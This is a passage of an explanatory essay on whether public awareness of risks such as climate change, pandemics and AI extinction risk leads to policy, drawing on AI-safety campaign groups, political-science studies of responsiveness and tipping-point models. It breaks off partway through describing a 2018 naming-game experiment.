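# How public concern about a technological risk becomes policy: evidence from climate change, pandemics and AI

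## What does it mean to say that public awareness triggers policy?

Governments regulate dangerous technologies for many reasons, and public worry is one of them. Worried people can vote officials out, answer pollsters, write to their representatives, march, or join groups that campaign on their behalf. People who want action on a large danger therefore often start by telling more people about it, assuming that policy will follow once enough of the public is worried. Climate change, pandemics and artificial intelligence (AI) offer a good deal of evidence on that assumption. Climate change has worried people for decades, COVID-19 made pandemics a widespread worry within weeks, and worry about AI has grown since ChatGPT was released in late 2022.

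For AI, the Existential Risk Observatory, a small Dutch foundation that informs the public about threats to humanity's survival, states the assumption most plainly in its 2026 post *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. ("Xrisk" is short for existential risk, here the risk that AI causes human extinction.) The Observatory asks Americans to list the events most likely to cause extinction and counts anyone who names AI without a prompt as aware. It concluded that higher awareness "seems to result in a significantly higher chance of meaningful risk mitigation", and it counted American or global regulation as mitigation.

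Its director, Otto Barten, had earlier made a stronger claim. When the Observatory put awareness at about 15%, he called low awareness "a major reason" why bills such as SB-1047, a Californian proposal on the safety of the most capable AI models, do not pass. He argued that people have no reason to solve a problem they do not see.

Regulation was a later addition to this theory. In its founding post of 2021, the Existential Risk Observatory expected awareness to bring talent, funding, new institutes, higher priority among people who already knew of the danger, and a more diverse field, but it did not list laws. The mission statement that London Futurists quoted also makes a modest claim, that awareness of a problem is "the first step towards solving it". The Observatory's surveys count how many people think of AI when they think of extinction, but they don't show what a government would do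 about it. After the survey of December 2025, Otto Barten himself thought a majority for rules aimed specifically at extinction risk was "still unlikely".

### The chain from awareness to an enforced rule

Several things have to happen before public opinion about a risk leads to an enforced law. People have to learn that the risk exists (awareness) and find it worrying (concern). They have to care about it enough, relative to other issues, for it to affect how they vote (salience). Some of them have to organise so that officials notice. Officials then have to put the risk on their agenda, the short list of problems they are currently working on. Finally, a legislature or agency has to adopt a rule, and someone has to enforce it.

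That makes six steps after awareness. If each succeeded four times in five, independently of the others, awareness would lead to an enforced rule about one time in four (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). This number is only an illustration, and officials sometimes skip steps by acting on expert advice that the public never hears. More awareness helps a great deal if too little awareness is holding policy back, but hardly at all if some later step almost always fails.

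Awareness of a risk is different from concern about it. The best test of awareness is whether people name the risk unprompted. Concern is what they express when an interviewer asks whether the risk worries them, and the question itself reminds them of it. Someone may know the argument that AI could cause extinction and think it nonsense, or true but remote. Someone else may tell a pollster that she is very worried about a risk she rarely thinks about. Concern also doesn't always lead people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a message test with 1,063 respondents in which warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and warnings about existential risk had the least in every demographic group.

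Drinking water shows how wide the gap between concern and salience can be. Gallup's *Americans' Rating of Environment Hits New Low* reports that in March 2026, 56% of Americans worried "a great deal" about polluted drinking water, more than about any of the seven other environmental problems listed, and 63% thought the government was doing too little to protect the environment. On the same dates, Gallup asked an open question about the most important problem facing the country. So few people mentioned the environment, pollution or climate change that Gallup (2026) marks the category with an asterisk, which usually means less than half a percent. By comparison, 28% named government and poor leadership, 15% the economy in general, and 14% immigration. By September, the environment had reached 1% in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series.

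A standard model of voting explains how this can happen. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, wrote it roughly as follows:

U_i = a + B Σ_j b_ij |S_ij − Q_j|^x + u_i

Here U_i is how much voter i likes a politician, S_ij is the voter's position on issue j, and Q_j is the politician's position. B is negative, so support falls as the distance between their positions grows, and x lets support fall faster than the distance grows. The constant is a, and u_i covers everything else. The weight b_ij is the salience of issue j to voter i. Each voter's weights add up to 1, so one issue can gain weight only if others lose it. Concern isn't limited in this way, so a person can worry a great deal about all eight of Gallup's environmental problems and still choose a candidate based on grocery prices.

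The question about the most important problem is an imperfect guide to those weights. In Wlezien's account, people name the issue on which weight multiplied by dissatisfaction is greatest, so mentions can rise because conditions got worse or a rival problem went away, even if the weight stayed the same. In *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, Jennings and Wlezien (2011) found strikingly similar answers when the question asked about the most important "issue" instead, and concluded that a good measure of importance "remains elusive". Good Authority, a political science site, points out that some researchers also doubt that the importance people state in surveys predicts their votes. Gallup's figures therefore show that people name drinking water far less often than other problems when they have to choose. The number of votes it decides has to be inferred, though the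 inference is fairly safe.

Scholars also use "salience" to mean the attention an issue gets from important political actors. *Political Ideology and Issue Importance* distinguishes this from the issue's importance to individuals. This attention is part of the agenda, which comes later in the chain from public awareness to policy.

### Where campaigners think the chain breaks

A lawmaker can respond to public concern only if she can see it. Da Rui and Fournes concentrate on this step in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. Their group, PauseAI, campaigns for an international halt to the most advanced AI development. They argued that unorganised private concern "constitutes virtually no pressure", while the AI industry can pay for steady, well-aimed pressure. They borrowed the sociologist Charles Tilly's idea that politicians judge a movement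 by its worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. On this view, even a flood of clumsy letters works, because it shows a representative how many voters will remember the issue. PauseAI UK similarly describes its job as turning "loose public concern into a focused political force". Da Rui and Fournes's main evidence that politicians need to see public concern is a conversation in Brussels, in which Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with them but asked for more public support. One anecdote from a group that is using it to raise money does not prove much, but it does describe a politician for whom awareness and agreement were not enough.

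ControlAI, which wants an international ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), sees the main obstacle at the first step, awareness. After more than 300 meetings with lawmakers, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour wrote in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* that most had never heard anyone explain the extinction risk, and that "basic awareness" was the primary bottleneck. They expected little of the usual fight between interest groups, since almost nobody wants to die. In *The Spectre haunting the AI Safety Community*, Alfour would inform every politician first and consider compromises only afterwards. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* makes a related argument: good practices already exist, but the people who shape and enforce AI policy do not apply them because most do not believe in the problem.

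PauseAI's *Theory of Change* gives nearly the opposite diagnosis. It says that the public already wants AI slowed down, and that the main obstacle is a race between companies and countries that want to lead. Politicians who understood the risk, it argues, might still refuse to give up the economic and strategic gains. A critic in the discussion of ControlAI's *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* described the dispute as "mistake vs conflict theory", meaning a disagreement over whether politicians fail to act because they are misinformed or because they want something else.

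ControlAI's results fit both readings. By its own count, about half of the UK lawmakers it briefs go on to support its campaign, so information evidently persuades some people. But lawmakers give up very little by signing a campaign statement. The race would begin to matter when a bill threatened investment or a military advantage, and signing doesn't show how a lawmaker would vote then.

What the public worries about may also shape what a law covers. Miotti and his colleagues insisted that awareness must concern extinction specifically, because they thought a vague dislike of AI leads to weak and unfocused policies. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* relies instead on everyday worries that would make AI salient and create "policy demand" for structural measures. This second route looks easier to start but harder to direct, since voters who are anxious about their jobs may well get a law about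 jobs.

Even when the public is concerned about a problem, a policy that addresses it can be reversed or go unenforced after it is adopted. *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports a Pew survey in which more than half of Americans considered climate change a very or moderately big problem. Yet the federal government under President Trump quickly reversed policies to boost clean technology and lower emissions, some of them older than the Biden administration. A legislature can also keep a rule in place but provide no money to enforce it.

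### A ladder of policy responses

"Policy" can mean anything from a speech to a treaty with inspectors. If a speech counts, the claim that awareness triggers policy is easy to confirm, so a fair test has to specify how far a government went.

| Policy response | What the government does | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | An official or lawmaker names the risk in public | A commitment to act |
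| Hearing or inquiry | A parliament or agency takes evidence, debates or reports | A decision |
| Voluntary deal | Companies or states promise to behave in a certain way | A legal penalty for breaking the promise |
| Disclosure rule | A law makes companies report their plans, tests or accidents | A limit on what they may do |
| Binding limit | A law forbids or requires certain conduct, with penalties | Staff and money to police it over time |
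| Binding and funded rule | A limit comes with an enforcer whose powers and budget outlast an election | Proof that the rule reduces the risk |

The order reflects how much a government commits and how hard the commitment is to reverse. Governments can skip rungs, and a careful voluntary agreement may do more good than a badly drafted ban. Much of the work on pandemics consists of stockpiles, laboratories and vaccine plants, so the equivalent of the top rung is a fund that continues after the emergency ends.

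ControlAI's record shows why the distinctions matter. The group reports that more than 110 UK lawmakers support its campaign, and it counts two debates in the House of Lords and several hearings in the Canadian Parliament. These are real responses, but they all sit on the lowest two rungs. Miotti and colleagues also hoped for American steps towards negotiating a ban, and guessed that the campaign had about a 10% chance of winning one with $50 million a year and about a 30% chance with $500 million. The treaties that PauseAI cites as precedents, on blinding laser weapons and on the CFCs that damaged the ozone layer, belong on or near the top rung.

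### What exactly would tip?

Campaigners often hope for a tipping point, a level beyond which a small increase produces a large change that sustains itself. The term can refer to public opinion, official attention or policy, and a large change in one may not lead to a large change in the others.

Opinion tips when people adopt a view because others around them hold it, so the view keeps spreading without further news or events. A steep rise in public awareness is not enough to show tipping, because a run of news can also cause it. The Existential Risk Observatory described its own awareness curve as steepening, and suspected that the causes were faster AI progress and a summer of heavily reported AI incidents. If awareness rises only when there is fresh news, opinion has not yet tipped.

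Official attention can jump within days, as ministers, journalists and legislators each turn to a subject because the others have. Da Rui and Fournes borrowed the idea of a "moment of the whirlwind" from the writers Mark and Paul Engler. In such a moment, a triggering event brings a surge of participation and briefly makes the politically impossible achievable. Da Rui and Fournes expected that only an existing movement could use it. Other issues usually compete for this kind of attention, so a parliament can spend a month on a risk and then return to the budget.

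Policy reaches a tipping point only when it becomes difficult to reverse. Companies may have invested because of a rule, an agency may have staff and defenders, or other countries may have signed up. Da Rui and Fournes described one such mechanism, arguing that each country that adopts AI rules makes it harder for the rest to hold out. Such mechanisms may not prevent reversal. In the United States, a new administration undid large climate measures while most of the public still considered climate change a big problem.

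### Why the order of events proves little

When concern about a risk rises one year and a law passes the next, sometimes the concern produced the law, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did. Opinion also responds to government. Gallup found in March 2026 that 60% of Republicans and 6% of Democrats thought the quality of the environment was improving, and that both parties' views had swung sharply with the party of the president. The environment doesn't change that fast after an inauguration, so people were reacting to who was in charge, to what their own side's leaders said, or to the policies themselves. Wlezien used American defence spending to test whether survey answers about the "most important problem" are a good measure of importance. He allowed for influence in both directions by looking at how the public responds to policy as well as how policymakers respond to the public.

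A single event can also move both public awareness and policy. *Go Mobilize*, a study of what AI campaigners might learn from the protests against genetically modified crops, credits a few trigger events with rapid shifts in public opinion and a crucial part in Europe's turn towards regulation. Officials saw those events too, and some might have acted even if public opinion had not changed. The same problem arises with AI in 2026, since lawmakers read the news that apparently made the Observatory's respondents more aware. Campaigns make the cause even harder to identify. ControlAI briefs lawmakers and advertises to the public at the same time, so a speech in Parliament after a rise in awareness may be entirely the result of the briefing.

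Timing can also mislead when a law comes before public concern, because the expectation of that concern may have helped cause the law. Politicians care about the next election, so a government that expects voters to start worrying about a risk may legislate before the worry appears in any survey.

Comparisons provide better evidence. If public concern affects policy, places that saw the same event but worried about it to different degrees should have adopted different rules, and lawmakers with more worried voters should have voted differently from their colleagues. The rules should also address what people were worried about, and weaken when the worry fades. Testing this requires data on many issues over many years. Political scientists have that data for ordinary policies such as defence spending, but not yet for AI.

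## How much does public opinion move policy in general?

Political scientists usually express responsiveness, the degree to which policy changes when public preferences change, as the slope of a line. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, gives the standard equation:

Policy = α + β × Preferences + e

"Preferences" is the level of public support for a measure, and "Policy" is what the government does, often just whether it adopts the measure. The slope β is responsiveness, or how much the chance of adoption rises with each extra point of support. The constant α is a general lean towards doing more or less than the public wants, and e is everything else that affects policy, such as party programmes, tight budgets and lobbying. If α is low enough, majorities can lose often even where β is large.

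Studies of this kind measure what people want the government to do, not how aware or concerned they are. They can therefore show whether public demands affect government decisions, but not whether concern leads people to demand anything in particular.

### When opinion shifts

Page and Shapiro (1983), in *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, compared changes in Americans' policy preferences between 1935 and 1979 with changes in the policies themselves. They found considerable agreement, especially when the change in opinion was large, lasting and on a salient issue. Summarizing this line of research in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Gilens and Page (2014) report that policy moves in the same direction as public preferences about two-thirds of the time, and that federal policy agrees with the majority about equally often. A coin toss would get the direction right half the time.

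"Salient" has an unusual meaning in that result. According to Wikisum's *Page and Shapiro*, an archived set of anonymous student notes and so a weak source, the 1983 paper treated an issue as more salient when fewer people answered "I don't know". By that test, an issue that most people have an opinion on, probably including polluted drinking water, is salient even if it doesn't affect how they vote.

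Page and Shapiro also presented evidence that opinion affects policy more than policy affects opinion, though they warned against concluding that policy responds to opinion throughout American politics. According to the student notes, the order of events cannot show whether a change began with the public. If a president campaigns for a measure, wins the public over and then signs it, opinion changes before policy does, even though the president started both changes.

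Historical work can help because archives sometimes show whether officials looked at polls and what they did next. In *Studying Substantive Democracy*, Jacobs and Shapiro (1994) reviewed case studies and statistics, and reported a systematic relationship between opinion and decisions in the United States and Western Europe, on subjects from national security to social security. Jacobs had used interviews and archives to trace how the American and British governments made health policy.

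Researchers can also check whether opinion moves policy by following many American state governments over a long period. O'Connell, in *Dynamic Responsiveness in the American States, 1936 to 2014*, summarises research in which state policy changed along with the public's policy views. Shifts in opinion may even have mattered more than which party voters put in office. If so, a campaign might move policy between elections.

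By 2003 the sociologist Paul Burstein had systematically coded the results of studies published in major journals and covered by major literature reviews. He found that public opinion had a substantial impact on policy, and that the impact was greater on issues the public considered important. It remained strong after he allowed for the activities of political organisations and elites. He saw no significant change in responsiveness over time. However, he concluded that researchers could generalise from this evidence only to a limited extent.

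### The issues nobody polls about

Pollsters tend to ask about issues that are in the news and on which they expect people to have opinions. They seldom ask about depreciation schedules or the licensing of radio spectrum. Studies based on existing polls therefore cover an unusual set of issues. If governments listen more when the public is paying attention, these studies will make governments look more responsive than they are.

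An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a legislature deals with 100 issues and pollsters ask about the 30 most prominent. Policy agrees with the majority on 20 of those 30 and on 35 of the other 70, the half expected by chance. Based on the polled issues alone, policy agrees with the majority 67% of the time. Across all 100 issues, it does so 55% of the time.

Barabas (2016), in *Democracy's Denominator*, started instead from hundreds of issues on the American national agenda between 1947 and 2000, and found that public opinion was mostly unrelated to policy outcomes. He then reviewed published work and found that the answer depended on whether researchers started from the polls or from the agenda. Burstein came to share the concern about sampling. In his later book, *American Public Opinion, Advocacy, and Policy in Congress*, he argued for sampling policies so that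 the results would apply to policymaking in general. One favorable reviewer concluded from the book that the public cares less about policy than democratic theory assumes, and that there is less campaigning for or against policies than scholars of social movements had thought.

Sampling explains much of the gap between Burstein's review and Barabas's result, but not all of it. *Democracy's Denominator* reports that, within Barabas's own sample, opinion and policy were negatively related on highly salient issues that attracted media attention. If poll-based studies exaggerate responsiveness because they favour prominent issues, those issues should have shown more responsiveness than the rest. Media coverage is a different measure of salience from the number of "don't know" answers, and it may pick up deadlock, because a popular bill leaves the news quickly if it passes easily but stays there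 for years if the parties fight over it. This is only a guess at the cause, but it would produce the negative relationship without any official deliberately defying the public.

The evidence for a link is firmer when the outcome is official attention. *Who Leads?*, a study of legislators and the public on social media, cites earlier research on what Americans call the country's most important problem. For the economy, health, the environment and foreign trade, changes in the share of Americans naming the issue correlated strongly with changes in its share of congressional hearings. Hearings are on the second-lowest rung of the ladder of policy responses. Congress can hold more hearings on the public's priorities and still pass laws that bear little relation to what the public wanted.

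### Majorities that do not get their way

American states differ in both opinion and law, so researchers can compare them to see whether opinion matters and how often the majority gets its way. Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips (2012) used national surveys to estimate support in each state for 39 policies in eight areas, including abortion, health care and education. State policy was highly responsive to opinion on the specific policy, but it matched what the majority wanted only about half the time, a shortfall they called the "democratic deficit". Hare and Monogan, in *The democratic deficit on salient issues* (2018), studied the question again using a 2014 survey and seven issues on immigration and health.

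Policy can respond strongly to public opinion even when majorities often lose. For example, a law might have a 10% chance of adoption when 40% of a state supports it, a 30% chance at 55% support and a 60% chance at 70%. More support raises the chance of adoption, so β is well above zero, but a law with 55% support still fails more often than it passes. Vetoes, crowded agendas and the general difficulty of passing laws all lower α. Crossing 50% may therefore have no special importance for a campaign, and raising support from 55% to 70% could improve its chances more than winning a majority did.

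Lax and Phillips found that salience was among the largest influences on the deficit, together with term limits and how professional a state's legislature was. But the evidence on institutions is mixed. The research O'Connell summarises, which covers a much longer period, found little consistent support for the idea that term limits, direct democracy or campaign finance limits make states more responsive.

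Counting majorities can also misrepresent what the public wants. Most people might support a minimum wage of $12 an hour and also support one of $11 or $15, so a poll on one figure doesn't show which they prefer. Support for spending tends to fall when the question mentions higher taxes, cuts elsewhere or debt. Polls that omit these costs may therefore overstate support for expensive climate policies, and some of the democratic deficit may come from such polls.

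### Whose opinion?

Gilens and Page argued that even the two-thirds figure might not show that the public influences policy. If wealthy people and organised groups drive policy, and average citizens usually agree with them, policy will match average opinion even if officials ignore it. Researchers call this coincidental representation.

Gilens collected 1,779 proposed policy changes from American polls between 1981 and 2002. For each, he estimated support at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income and checked whether the change became law within four years. To separate the influence of different groups, Gilens and Page put the preferences of average and affluent citizens into one statistical model with the positions of interest groups. They concluded that economic elites and business groups had substantial independent influence, while average citizens and mass-based groups had "little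 or no independent influence".

This result became one of the most cited in political science, and it would discourage any campaign that relies on ordinary voters. The main objection is that the income groups rarely disagree. Using Gilens's data, Wlezien, in *On Policy Responsiveness* (2026), reports that majorities of the rich and the middle agreed on over 90% of the issues, and majorities of all three groups on over 80%. Bashir (2015) had made a similar criticism. Support among the rich and the middle differed by less than 6 percentage points on average. Officials who always sided with the rich would therefore decide differently from officials who always sided with the middle on only about one issue in ten, or roughly 180 of the 1,779.

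On those issues the rich had a modest advantage. Wlezien cites a count by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) in which the rich got their way about 53% of the time, counting a successful defence of the status quo as a win. Changes that the rich supported and the middle opposed became law 36% of the time, compared with 26% for changes that the middle supported and the rich opposed. The poor did worse, getting 19% of the changes that they supported and both other groups opposed. Persson and Sundell (2024) found a similarly slight edge for the rich in many other countries. Wlezien does not consider this good news for democracy, since the rich would never win such disputes if the middle controlled policy.

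Peter Enns took the objection further in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), arguing that policy ends up about where the middle would want it even on issues that divide the middle from the wealthy. The preferences of the two groups are so similar (their correlation is 0.94) that Gilens restricted his comparison to policies on which their support differed by more than 10 points. In a 2026 article, Enns argues that this restriction created Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each part of the data disappears when a researcher combines the parts. The following invented figures show how.

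| Type of policy | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Share that becomes law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affluent like it more | 30% | 50% | 35% |
| Affluent like it more | 50% | 70% | 45% |
| Affluent like it less | 50% | 30% | 25% |
| Affluent like it less | 70% | 50% | 35% |

Within each type of policy, policies with 20 points more support among the poor have a 10-point higher chance of adoption. When the types are combined, the average chance of adoption is 35% whether support among the poor is 30%, 50% or 70%, so the poor seem to have no influence. At the same three levels of support among the affluent, the chance still rises from 25% to 35% to 45%.

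The same table would also result if officials listened only to the affluent, since adoption rises exactly with affluent support. Enns accepts that Gilens's data cannot settle which income group has more influence, and his simulations show that failing to find a difference does not prove that officials respond to everyone. He therefore ends by analysing the public as a whole. He found that policy change reflected the general public's preferences even after he allowed for the positions of business and mass-based groups, which contradicts the most pessimistic reading of Gilens and Page.

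This evidence does not rule out outsized influence by the very rich. A family at the 90th percentile earned just over $155,000 in 2022, which Enns compares to the income of two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California. Gilens's surveys contain no usable sample of billionaires or large donors. Unequal influence may also begin before any poll is taken, because officials and well-connected groups help decide which problems the country debates and which questions pollsters ask. Still, the evidence gives little reason to think that income differences alone would block a policy that rich, middle-income and poor people all want. An organised industry with a large stake in the outcome is a more likely obstacle.

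### Why demand falls once governments act

The studies so far treat opinion as a cause and policy as a result. Christopher Wlezien's thermostatic model, which he introduced in 1995, adds an influence in the other direction. A thermostat turns the heating on while a room is colder than the chosen setting and turns it off once the room is warm. In the model, the public has a preferred level of policy, P*, and compares it with the actual level, P. The difference is its relative preference, R:

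R = P* − P

People want more when R is positive and less when it is negative. Most surveys measure something close to R. The General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, asks whether the country spends too little, too much or about the right amount on defence. Few respondents could name their ideal defence budget.

Suppose a scale from 0 to 100 describes how strictly a government regulates a dangerous technology. Each year the government closes half of the previous year's gap between how strict people wanted the rules to be and how strict they thought the rules were. An accident in year 4 makes people want stricter rules, and by year 6 the memory has faded.

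| Year | Preferred level, P* | Actual level, P | Relative preference, R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 20 | +40 |
| 2 | 60 | 40 | +20 |
| 3 | 60 | 50 | +10 |
| 4 (accident) | 75 | 55 | +20 |
| 5 | 75 | 65 | +10 |
| 6 (memory fades) | 60 | 70 | −10 |
| 7 | 60 | 65 | −5 |

From year 1 to year 3, demand for more regulation drops by three-quarters because people have received most of what they wanted. The amount of regulation they want has not changed, though a campaigner who saw only the polls might think they had lost interest. In year 4, demand for more regulation is no higher than in year 2, although people now want much stricter rules. In year 6, the public turns against regulation it had asked for, and the government begins to loosen it.

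Soroka and Wlezien (2012), in *Policy Representation*, report that the public responds to policy change in many areas and in several countries. They argue that this gives politicians both information about what people want and a reason to provide it. Wlezien found that presidents' budget requests for American defence followed public preferences, and that Congress then adjusted the requests to match those preferences more closely. If leaders simply talked the public into whatever they planned to do, more policy should come with more support for it, but where the thermostat operates, support for further policy falls as policy increases. Politicians also do not seem to prepare opinion regularly in advance, since later changes in policy do little to predict current preferences.

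The thermostat works only when people have at least a rough idea of what the government has done, and on many subjects they have none. Federal systems complicate it further, because people may want less from one level of government after another level has acted. A state law on a new technology could therefore reduce demand for a national one.

The equation has two further implications, which are inferences, not findings. First, people respond to the policy they believe exists, so if they mistake a voluntary deal for a binding rule, R will fall as if the rule were real, and the pressure to adopt one will ease. Second, each success reduces demand for the next, so policy settles near the preferred level instead of passing a tipping point. To keep strict rules in place, a movement would have to raise P* permanently, or the rules would have to gain defenders who no longer depend on public demand.

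### Business power on quiet issues

Large groups of people are hard to organise when each person has only a small stake. Gilens and Page cite the economist Mancur Olson's explanation that everyone gains from the group's success whether or not they help, so most people leave the work to others. A few companies with a lot of money at stake face this problem much less. Gilens and Page also cite the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's suggestion that business groups tend to beat ordinary citizens when a conflict involves few people and is not very visible.

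The political scientist Pepper Culpepper developed this into a theory of "quiet politics", using rules on corporate takeovers in Europe and Japan. Such rules matter enormously to managers but hardly at all to most voters. On a subject like this, a minister who sides with business loses no votes. Legislators rely on companies for technical knowledge, and journalists have little reason to question what the companies tell them. Business may still win if the subject becomes salient, but it has to do so in public and with smaller advantages, because the minister now has votes to lose and a rival can win some by attacking the industry.

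Culpepper's theory implies that awareness campaigns can change policy by making an issue salient, even if support stays the same. Most people may already favour a rule that never passes because nobody bases their vote on it. Burstein's finding that salience increases the effect of opinion fits this theory. Barabas's negative result on heavily covered issues fits it badly, unless the coverage reflects fights that had already reached deadlock. Culpepper claims only that business *can* lose on salient issues, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

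Some studies of lobbying find that interest groups have little effect, and others find that they are mostly good at preventing change. Preventing change is enough for an industry that the law does not yet restrict, as is common with new technologies. An industry that expects to lose a public argument can also spend money on elections to try to influence who sits in the legislature, as AI companies have done.

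Politicians can also fail to respond for less calculated reasons. *In a democracy, the people are supposed to get what they want*, part of a 2026 debate among political scientists, lists conditions that government must meet: representatives must perceive public preferences correctly, have strong enough incentives to act on them, and be able to overcome legal, financial and political barriers. Politicians often misjudge what their voters want, though they appear to judge better on issues that voters care about. Ryan (2026), in *A forum on representation and responsiveness in public policy*, introduced the debate by contrasting Wlezien, who sees a surprising amount of agreement between what people want and what they get, with the more pessimistic views in recent work. But Wlezien expects responsiveness mainly on highly salient issues and at a general level, such as whether the government should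 do more or less.

That leaves the details of policy to the people who follow them. A legislature can pass a popular law in general terms and ask an agency to decide which products the law covers, what counts as a violation and how much companies must disclose. The agency may make those decisions a year later, when few voters are still paying attention but the affected companies are attending its meetings.

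## Is there a share of the public at which change tips?

If each extra point of public support improves a measure's chances a little, no level of support is special. Campaigners who hope for a tipping point expect that once a certain share of the public supports a change, most of the rest will follow without further persuasion. Social scientists call that share a critical mass. Three figures for it are widely cited, 10%, 25% and 3.5%, but none comes from research on public awareness of a risk.

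### How one person can stop a crowd

The sociologist Mark Granovetter wanted to explain why similar crowds can behave very differently. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), he gave each member of an imaginary crowd a threshold, the number of others who must join a riot before that person will. At that number, the person expects to gain more than they lose by joining. Someone who would riot alone has a threshold of 0. A cautious person might wait for 90 others, since the police are less likely to catch any one rioter in a big crowd.

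Suppose each of 100 people will join a riot once a certain number of others have joined, and these thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 join. Now change one person's threshold from 1 to 2. The first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be second, and the riot ends with one rioter. Anyone who judged the two crowds by their behaviour would think they had very different views, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

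Granovetter's general rule is:

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

Here r(t) is the share of the crowd taking part at time t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower. Participation stops changing when F(r) = r. Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25, and varied only the standard deviation. When it was below about 12.2, around six people or fewer ended up joining the riot. When it was just above that value, nearly everyone joined.

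The same equation shows that a critical mass can vary in size. With an average threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 10, a crowd hardly riots on its own. But if an outside event briefly pushes participation above roughly 14%, almost everyone eventually joins. With an average threshold of 40, the event has to push participation to about 37%. The tipping share therefore depends on how reluctant people are to go first, which surveys of awareness and concern don't measure. It also depends on the action, because a person may be willing to answer a pollster alone but join a march only if many others do.

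Real crowds are probably less fragile than the example of the single missing rioter implies. Granovetter's people act like switches, doing nothing until the crowd reaches their threshold and always joining once it does. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, let people act a little unpredictably instead. Each person joins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L)))

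where T is the person's threshold, L is the percentage already taking part, and m sets how closely people stick to their thresholds. With m = 0.2, a person with threshold 2 who sees one rioter in a crowd of 100 joins with a probability of about 45%, so the gap that stopped the riot no longer reliably stops it. Macy and Evtushenko found that this small amount of randomness removed most of the unpredictability. It could also start a cascade in a group that had too few people willing to go first.

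### Opinions people keep to themselves

A public that looks passive may be close to acting. The economist Timur Kuran used this possibility in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) to explain why some major revolutions surprised almost everyone. He argued that people who come to dislike their government tend to hide it as long as the opposition seems weak. He called this preference falsification. If a minor event makes the opposition look slightly larger, the least timid speak out, which makes it look larger still, and a government that seemed unshakeable can quickly lose its support.

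A related problem is pluralistic ignorance, in which many members of a group misjudge what the others think. Preference falsification can cause it, but so can never discussing a subject. Suppose 60 people in 100 favour a rule and each believes that only 30 do. Someone who would speak up if half the group agreed will stay quiet, even though more than half do. Surveys have found such misjudgements about climate policy. Where they exist, a campaign might achieve more by telling people what others think than by telling them about the risk.

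There is a hint of something similar for AI. In 2024 the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, and estimated that 9% of the public would name AI. When the polling firm YouGov offered people a list of threats in 2023, about 17% picked AI. The pattern was reversed for climate change, which 58% named without a list and 38% picked from YouGov's. People gave fewer answers to YouGov, which would lower most of its figures. Rethink Priorities suggested two explanations for the AI result, and called both speculative. People may not think of AI until a list reminds them, or they may think of it but worry about looking silly. Only the second would mean that people are hiding a concern they might voice if they knew others shared it. A survey could help to separate the two by also asking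 respondents how many other people they expect to name AI.

Hidden opinions should matter less in a democracy, where people can vote in secret and answer surveys anonymously. Yet in an interview with the magazine Persuasion, Kuran counted the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's election among the surprises that preference falsification explains. Both suggest that observers can misread the public, but they don't show a cascade, because voters could act on their private views without waiting for others to reveal theirs.

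Cascade models are also much easier to apply after an event than before it. Slee's (2012) critical essay, *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, described them as one of the strongest currents in the debate about the Arab Spring. Low enough thresholds among supporters would explain a protest that spreads, and a gap between thresholds would explain one that fizzles, so the models fit either outcome unless someone measures the thresholds in advance. Granovetter's original paper was theoretical and did not test the model on real crowds. It gives good reason to expect surprises, but a campaigner can't use it to find out how close the public is to one.

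### 10% in a simulation

The 10% figure comes from a computer model by physicists, computer scientists and mathematicians. In *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011) simulated agents who can hold opinion A, opinion B or both. At each step, a random speaker voices one of its opinions to a random listener. If the listener already holds that opinion, both agents drop the other opinion. If not, the listener adds it. An agent who holds only B therefore needs at least two conversations to give it up, one in which it hears A and another in which it and its partner settle on A.

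At the start, a share p of the agents hold A and can never change their minds. Everyone else holds B. When every agent can talk to every other, the time until all of them agree on A, T_c, grows with the number of agents, N, in one of two ways:

T_c ~ exp(α(p)N) when p is below the critical share

T_c ~ ln N when p is above it

The critical share is about 10%, and α(p) is a positive number that shrinks towards zero as p approaches that share. Going from 1,000 agents to 10,000 makes ln N about a third larger, but it raises exp(αN) to its tenth power, so a value of 10 becomes 10 billion. Below the critical share, a large population would therefore in practice never change.

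The shift is also hard to detect in advance. Just below the critical share, about 65% of the agents still hold only B, and almost none except the committed agents hold only A. Most of the rest hold both. Slightly above the critical share, B disappears. A poll that counted only firm views would therefore find almost no converts to A until shortly before all the agents adopted it.

However, in this model a committed minority of any size eventually wins if the population is finite. The 10% figure is the size above which winning takes a short time instead of an impossibly long one. The minority always wins because only its side has members who cannot change their minds. If even one agent were equally committed to B, the population could never agree completely on A. Xie and colleagues also limited the model to opinions that people can change easily. That might describe a casual view about AI,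 but hardly the position of a company whose product a law would restrict.

### 25% in a naming game

The 25% figure comes from an experiment reported in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018). Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired people at random, showed both the same picture of a face and asked them to type a name for it. Each earned 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't, though nobody's total could fall below zero. Players saw only their partner's answer, but every group soon settled on a single name.

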